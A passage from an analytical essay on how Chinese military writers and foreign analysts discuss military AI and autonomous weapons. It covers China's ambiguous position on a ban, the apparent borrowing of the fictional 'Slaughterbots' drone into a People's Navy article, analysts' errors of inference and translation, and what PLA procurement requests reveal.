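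The reviewers thought Scharre's four arms control proposals, which range from a ban on fully autonomous weapons to a general principle on human judgement, needed more explanation. They also objected to his calling Syria and Iraq "rogue states", to his use of the Japanese name for the disputed Diaoyu islands, and to his criticism of China and Russia.

Zhu and Long praised Scharre's classification as concise and clear. It counts a weapon that attacks on its own under human supervision as a kind of autonomous weapon, which would include the recallable swarm. They did not mention that China's diplomats had proposed a definition that excludes the swarm. They also repeated Scharre's point that no major military power was among the countries pushing for arms control, although China had announced its support for a ban the year before. They may have been following Scharre's book, which he had finished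 before the announcement, or they may not have regarded China's proposal as the kind of ban that campaigners wanted.

### Ambiguity and its motives

Kania's 2018 article suggested that the ambiguity in China's stance was strategic, which is the best-known explanation of it. On the day China announced its support for a ban, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania also pointed to the PLA's idea of "legal warfare" (法律战), the use of law to constrain an opponent and make its actions look illegitimate. By voicing support for a ban, China could pressure the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces are more sensitive to public opinion, while still developing its own weapons. She offered this as a possibility and had no internal Chinese document to prove it.

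Much of the evidence for a more charitable reading comes from the same article. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to unleash fully autonomous weapons, partly because the technology was brittle and partly because the Party wants tight control over its armed forces. Commanders who hesitate to give human subordinates much freedom have good reason to worry about machines that act unpredictably. She also cited the political scientist Iain Johnston's finding that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control agreements that constrained it. China's 2017 national AI plan had called for more international cooperation on AI law, so wanting to help write the rules was already public policy.

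In 2020 Kania complained that the Chinese delegation had not clarified its definition. China's 2022 working paper resolved some of the ambiguity. It kept all five characteristics, required a weapon to have every one of them to meet the definition, and openly opposed broader bans. This narrow position leaves the PLA free to build almost any autonomous weapon it is likely to want, as Kania had predicted.

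The paper is much weaker evidence of motive. A government that feared runaway weapons could have written it, and so could one that wanted credit for supporting a ban without restricting its own forces. In its paper for the CCW, China (2025) again described its approach as "responsible and constructive" and endorsed the law of war, which fits either motive. If China accepted a limit that constrained the PLA, such as a ban on weapons that nobody can recall after they lose radio contact, that would be stronger evidence. Internal rules would also be useful evidence, but the PLA has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

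### The "killer bee"

At least one military newspaper, *People's Navy*, mentioned the Geneva talks, but its article seems to mistake a campaign film for a real weapon. The article was part of a series on intelligentized warfare for naval personnel. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College published a translation in *Dominating the Battlefield* in April 2024 (Zhao and Su 2024). The Chinese original must date from after October 2022, because it discusses Xi's report to the 20th party congress.

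Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin described how small intelligent drones could attack deep inside enemy territory. Aircraft or artillery would scatter the drones, which would then find their own way into command posts and large weapon systems. The drones would act on authority that commanders had given them beforehand, without control from the rear. A drone that nobody can suspend after launch would fit neither of China's two categories. Zhao and Su also suggested that the drones could release "high-energy chemical weapons" to kill or injure key people. If the translation is right, this would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997.

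As an example of such a drone, they described "Killer Bee", an autonomous attack robot they said was on display at the CCW conference in November 2017. It was smaller than a hand, with wide-angle cameras, tactical sensors and "three explosives". It could operate in a swarm, fly indoors and enter through small holes to identify and attack a target.

This is almost certainly the drone in *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, to promote a ban. Campaigners showed it in Geneva during the November 2017 meeting. In the film, the head of an invented company presents a palm-sized drone to an audience in the style of a phone launch. An anonymous blog post from the last day of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), quotes part of his speech, in which he says the drone has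 cameras and sensors, recognises faces, and contains "three grams of shaped explosive".

The date, place, size and equipment all match, and "three explosives" looks like a garbled version of three grams. The meeting was a diplomatic conference on whether to restrict autonomous weapons, an unlikely place to exhibit a working one. Campaigners made the film as a warning, but the People's Navy article presented the drone as an example of a useful capability. It is unclear where the name "Killer Bee" came from or how the story got from the film to People's Navy. Zhao and Su may have copied it from an earlier Chinese article that had already left out the fact that the drone was fictional.

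Five years earlier, on 30 January 2019, The Washington Times (2019) had reported on a PLA Daily article by Li Minghai, which it dated to 19 January. The article described a similar drone, stealthy and the size of a beetle, that scans a soldier's face, strikes the head and can pierce the brain with its payload. The Washington Times presented the article as an outline of how the PLA planned to use AI, so its readers could easily have taken the drone for a Chinese project.

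The attack closely resembles the one in *Slaughterbots*, where the drone recognises a face and fires its charge into the skull. Li wrote fourteen months after the film came out, so he could have taken the idea from it, directly or through other Chinese writers. But a beetle is much smaller than the drone in the film, and insect-sized drones were already a common subject in military technology writing. The Washington Times quotes Li only in translation and does not give his source. Without his Chinese text, we cannot tell where he got the idea or whether he meant a Chinese weapon, a foreign one or an imaginary one.

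## How foreign analysts read the articles, and where the readings fail

The Washington Times based its story about the beetle-sized drone on a single article. Specialists at research institutes read far more articles, but they still had to decide how much they could infer about an army of two million people from an officer's essay.

Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), published that November by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was one of the first long studies of the subject. She used newspaper articles, government plans, technical papers, patents and conversations with PLA academics. She concluded that the PLA expected AI to change the character of war, would put particular emphasis on AI in command, and might accept less human control than the US military would. She described the report as initial and "not comprehensive".

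Gregory Allen relied more on meeting people for *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, which CNAS published in February 2019. He attended conferences in China and talked to officials, military researchers and company executives. He reported that Chinese officials worried about an AI arms race. He also quoted Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker Norinco, who said at a Beijing defence forum that no people would fight on future battlefields. Such remarks are more current than a printed essay, but an arms executive also has an interest in promoting his company's products.

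Two 2019 articles in the Jamestown Foundation's bulletin *China Brief* took different approaches. In February, Brent Eastwood's *A Smarter Battlefield?* drew on a handful of pieces from PLA Daily and the Xinhua news service. In April, Kania's *Learning Without Fighting* used reports of war-gaming contests. A program called Prophet 1.0 had beaten human teams seven games to one at the PLA's National Defense University in September 2017, and another program had beaten human players six to two in April 2018. These reports described actual events rather than forecasts, but the results came from the organisers and state media. Kania warned that real combat is much more complex than the games.

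In 2020 Ryan Fedasiuk of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed Chinese experts' journal writing on future military AI and reported their concerns about strategic stability and unintended escalation. Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET began with 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. The writers worried about collecting and managing military data, poor sensors, weak testing, and communications that might fail in a major war. Many also doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. Bresnick contrasted these doubts with American accounts of China's views.

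*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) is the most recent of these reviews. It covers more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, many of them about logistics or speeding up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

| Study | Newspapers and news services | Journals | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
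| Kania, 2017 | PLA Daily, China Military Online, Xinhua | *China Military Science*, technical journals | Plans, patents, conversations |
| China Brief, February 2019 | PLA Daily, Xinhua | None directly | None |
| China Brief, April 2019 | Xinhua, Global Times | None | Contest organisers' announcements |
| Iida, 2022 | Mainly PLA Daily | A few | Official documents |
| CSET, 2024 | None in the sample | 130 articles, 59 read most closely | None in the sample |
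| Takagi, 2025 | About 370 PLA Daily theory articles | None in the sample | None in the sample |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | PLA Daily and other official media | 16 journals with PLA ties | Senior officers' statements |

### From one writer to "the PLA"

*Battlefield Singularity* takes its title from one author's idea, which it attributes to the PLA more broadly. In her summary, Kania credits the idea of a battlefield "singularity" to "certain PLA thinkers", and later she refers to "the PLA's speculation on the potential of a singularity in warfare". Her notes for the idea all lead to one article, which Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published just after the AlphaGo match.

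Chen's article, as Kania describes it, was also more cautious than its title suggests. Commanders would stop taking part in each combat decision but would keep ultimate authority, an arrangement known as "on the loop". Kania's suggestion that the PLA might take people "out of the loop" goes further. She did note that the PLA had no formal AI strategy she could identify, that its officers probably disagreed, and that a consensus on removing people was unlikely. But she put these necessary warnings in footnotes, where many readers will have missed them.

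Eastwood's conclusion went further beyond the evidence. He wrote in China Brief that the Chinese writers were "creating an underlying strategic doctrine", but signed articles cannot create doctrine on their own. Eastwood himself observed that Li Minghai had offered no concrete steps towards the "cloud brain" Li proposed, and he called several of Li's ideas aspirational.

Less than seven weeks later, *Intelligent Warfare Devp in China* (2019), from the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, repeated his conclusion almost word for word. In August 2019 Taiwan's defence ministry published a Chinese translation of the whole article, an American's English summary of Chinese essays, in its journal. All three versions rest on the same few sources, though a reader who found them all might take them for separate assessments.

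Dahm warned against this error, telling Western analysts to distinguish the central leadership's guidance from dissent or consensus in a debate. Pollpeter and Kerrigan likewise described the articles they studied as part of a continuing debate. The error still occurs. Wang and colleagues write that "many PLA decisionmakers" are starting to recognise the difficulties of adopting AI, but much of their evidence comes from academic journals. They acknowledge that such articles may not represent what the PLA does, and also cite officers' statements and news reports of AI in use.

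Wang and colleagues also found that PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on AI and kill chains during the period they studied, including some by authors at an air-defence brigade and a heavy combined-arms brigade. These authors are closer to the troops and may know more about daily military problems than the academics who dominated the earlier debate. Wang and colleagues also take reprints by Xinhua and other outlets as a sign that military leaders and the public are paying attention, but reprints show only that editors distributed the articles widely.

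### American ideas in Chinese articles

PLA writers follow American military research closely, so an analyst may mistake a translated American plan for a Chinese one. Kania notes that several of them studied Deep Green, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in the 2000s. Its software was meant to predict how a battle might develop and offer commanders possible courses of action. She also found that the PLA had taken its terms for combining human and machine intelligence mainly from American writing, often without defining them clearly.

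Dahm ran into the same difficulty when he introduced six principles of Chinese intelligentized warfare as "unique perspectives". He compared one principle's "ubiquitous networks" to DARPA's Mosaic Warfare, a scheme for flexible networks that armed forces can quickly rearrange. He presumed that the idea of a highly mobile autonomous force came from the US Army's concept of Multi-Domain Operations. He also traced "parallel operations" to an American theory.

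A Chinese description of an American programme is evidence of a Chinese plan only if the author recommends the programme for the PLA, or if a PLA unit pays for something similar. Bresnick dealt with part of this problem in his CSET study by recording whether each worry concerned China specifically or armed forces in general. He also put articles about foreign militaries in a separate category.

### Translation and selection

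Dahm's mistaken correction of the 2019 white paper did little to weaken his larger claim that PLA writers saw intelligentized war as growing out of informatized war, because Ma Rongsheng and others had written exactly that.

A Chinese driving metaphor has caused a less obvious problem. The phrase 弯道超车 means overtaking another car on a bend, and Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi used it about military AI. Kania translated it as an opportunity "to change paradigms", while Bresnick, writing for CSET, quotes Liu as hoping to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". Kania explains the literal meaning in a footnote, but her main text makes Liu appear to have a theory of military revolutions, when he was using a stock phrase about catching up.

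Vocabulary also affects which articles researchers find. Iida noticed that PLA authors had no fixed term for decisions shared between people and machines, and he listed three Chinese versions. A search for one of them would miss articles that use only the others. Bresnick searched a journal database with pairs of keywords, then read titles and abstracts to remove irrelevant results, but this step cannot recover articles the search missed. Takagi avoided the problem by reviewing a whole year of theory articles, though only from one newspaper.

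The choice of articles for close reading matters even more. Bresnick chose his 59 because they discussed obstacles, so they show what Chinese experts worry about but not how common those worries are. PLA authors wrote only 20 of them. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12, and the rest had other affiliations or none listed. Bresnick also treated a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that China was weak in it, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. The rule is sensible, but it may have led him to read some hopeful proposals as admissions of weakness.

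The choice of articles may also explain why the reviews disagree about risk. Takagi found many warnings in PLA Daily about runaway weapons and escalation, and Bresnick found similar fears in journals. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of either danger, but they had concentrated on articles about kill chains and logistics, where writers had less reason to discuss how a war might spread. PLA writers may also have become less worried, or less willing to say so, after 2023. To tell these explanations apart, a reviewer would have to read the same journals from both periods with the same questions.

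Early gaps in PLA writing were also a poor guide to what came later. In March 2017 Kania wrote in *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race* that worries about keeping a human "in the loop" appeared less common in PLA writing than in American debates, but that it was too early to predict what the PLA would do. Within three years PLA newspapers were debating the question at length.

### Secrecy and incentives

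Bresnick cautions in his CSET study that Chinese authors may not know about the PLA's most advanced systems, and that those who do may not be allowed to write about them. He adds that authors may censor themselves and that the state can remove whole publications, which would distort any sample.

Dahm nevertheless thinks deliberate deception is unlikely, because the journals are written for other Chinese experts. This is a good reason to doubt that the articles are disinformation for foreigners, but their assessments may still be slanted, since the Chinese readers may include people who decide on research money and promotions. The scholars Dahm cites all believed that China was well behind the United States in military AI. They may have been right, but a researcher who wanted a larger budget would write the same thing. Kania expected in 2017 that the PLA's services might use intelligentization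 to compete for resources.

Manufacturers have similar incentives to exaggerate. In 2020 Kania cautioned that outsiders could not easily judge weapons "described or advertised" as autonomous.

### Did the press lead or follow?

Pang Hongliang's article appeared 21 months before the congress order of 2017, so PLA Daily seems to have been ahead of the leadership, but the notes to *Battlefield Singularity* make the sequence less clear. According to Kania, Pang had been writing on the subject since at least the early 2000s, when he published a book about it. In August 2016 the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department, writing in the Party's main theoretical journal, *Seeking Truth*, called for the PLA to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command. The government's national AI plan of July 2017 then called for AI to support command decisions.

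Military theorists therefore had the idea first, but official bodies took it up before most of the newspaper debate happened. After the congress, writers could present their essays as responses to an order, as Ma Rongsheng did in PLA Daily on 4 July 2019.

Ma's opening line refers to the order in the 2017 congress report that Takagi overlooked. Kania had also quoted the passage in China Brief. Takagi chose to study 2023 because it was the year after Xi's remarks at the 2022 congress. His error could lead readers to take that year's articles on AI for a response to a new order, when authors had been responding to a similar one for five years. The error does not affect his findings about what the articles contain.

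Other errors are smaller. Eastwood called Li Minghai an analyst "from the PLA Daily", which suggests that he spoke for the newspaper, but Li worked at the National Defense University. Iida's English text once prints the Chinese characters for intelligentized war beside the words "informatized warfare".

Iida also proposed a way to tell when the debate was over. If PLA writers came to agree on how the two forms of war were related, he expected a white paper or congress report to set out a more concrete policy and include it in the military's long-term goals. The 2022 congress report named both forms but did not say how they were related.

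Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* a "decisive doctrinal turn" that made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. But Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had still published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized war. A reader of PLA Daily in 2016 could have guessed that the leadership would back military AI, but the articles did not reliably indicate which version it would choose.

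### Commentary and procurement

Purchasing records are better evidence of what the PLA wants than the articles are, because someone has to set aside money for the purchases. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. Bresnick's summary of CSET research lists purchases, many of them more mundane than a cloud brain, for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predicting when equipment will need repair, navigation, and target recognition.

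In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used a much larger collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the documents with keywords and a language model, translated them with a model, and checked a large subset by hand. Most of the requests they studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which they took as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes.

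The requests support the newspapers' emphasis on command. Many were for software to help officers understand events, plan operations or choose targets, and one was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests also fit Kania's earlier suggestion in *Battlefield Singularity* that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around weaknesses in its personnel. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

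The newspaper and the requests differ most on sensing. PLA Daily's theorists paid it little attention in 2023, yet PLA units wanted technology to detect American ships and submarines, improve sensors and combine data from many sources. The journals were a better guide here. The writers Bresnick studied had complained about data and sensors between 2020 and 2022, and the PLA sought remedies in the following two years. However, Bresnick worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

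Some of the apparent agreement also comes from how Probasco and colleagues defined their subject, which concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later reports. They did not count requests by purpose, so their work cannot show whether the PLA puts command ahead of unmanned weapons, as PLA Daily's authors did in 2023. They found no requests for major weapons systems, but the PLA had aimed the documents especially at companies it had not worked with before, and it is unlikely to buy a warship or a missile that way.

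A request also records only what a unit wanted. The unit may have received no usable bid, or bought a prototype and abandoned it. Other researchers cannot easily check the requests, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the references as too sensitive.

The requests also cannot settle whether software should have permission to fire, a question that divided PLA Daily writers in 2019. An officer could check each strike that a targeting program proposes or approve the whole list without looking, and the PLA could buy the same program for either purpose.
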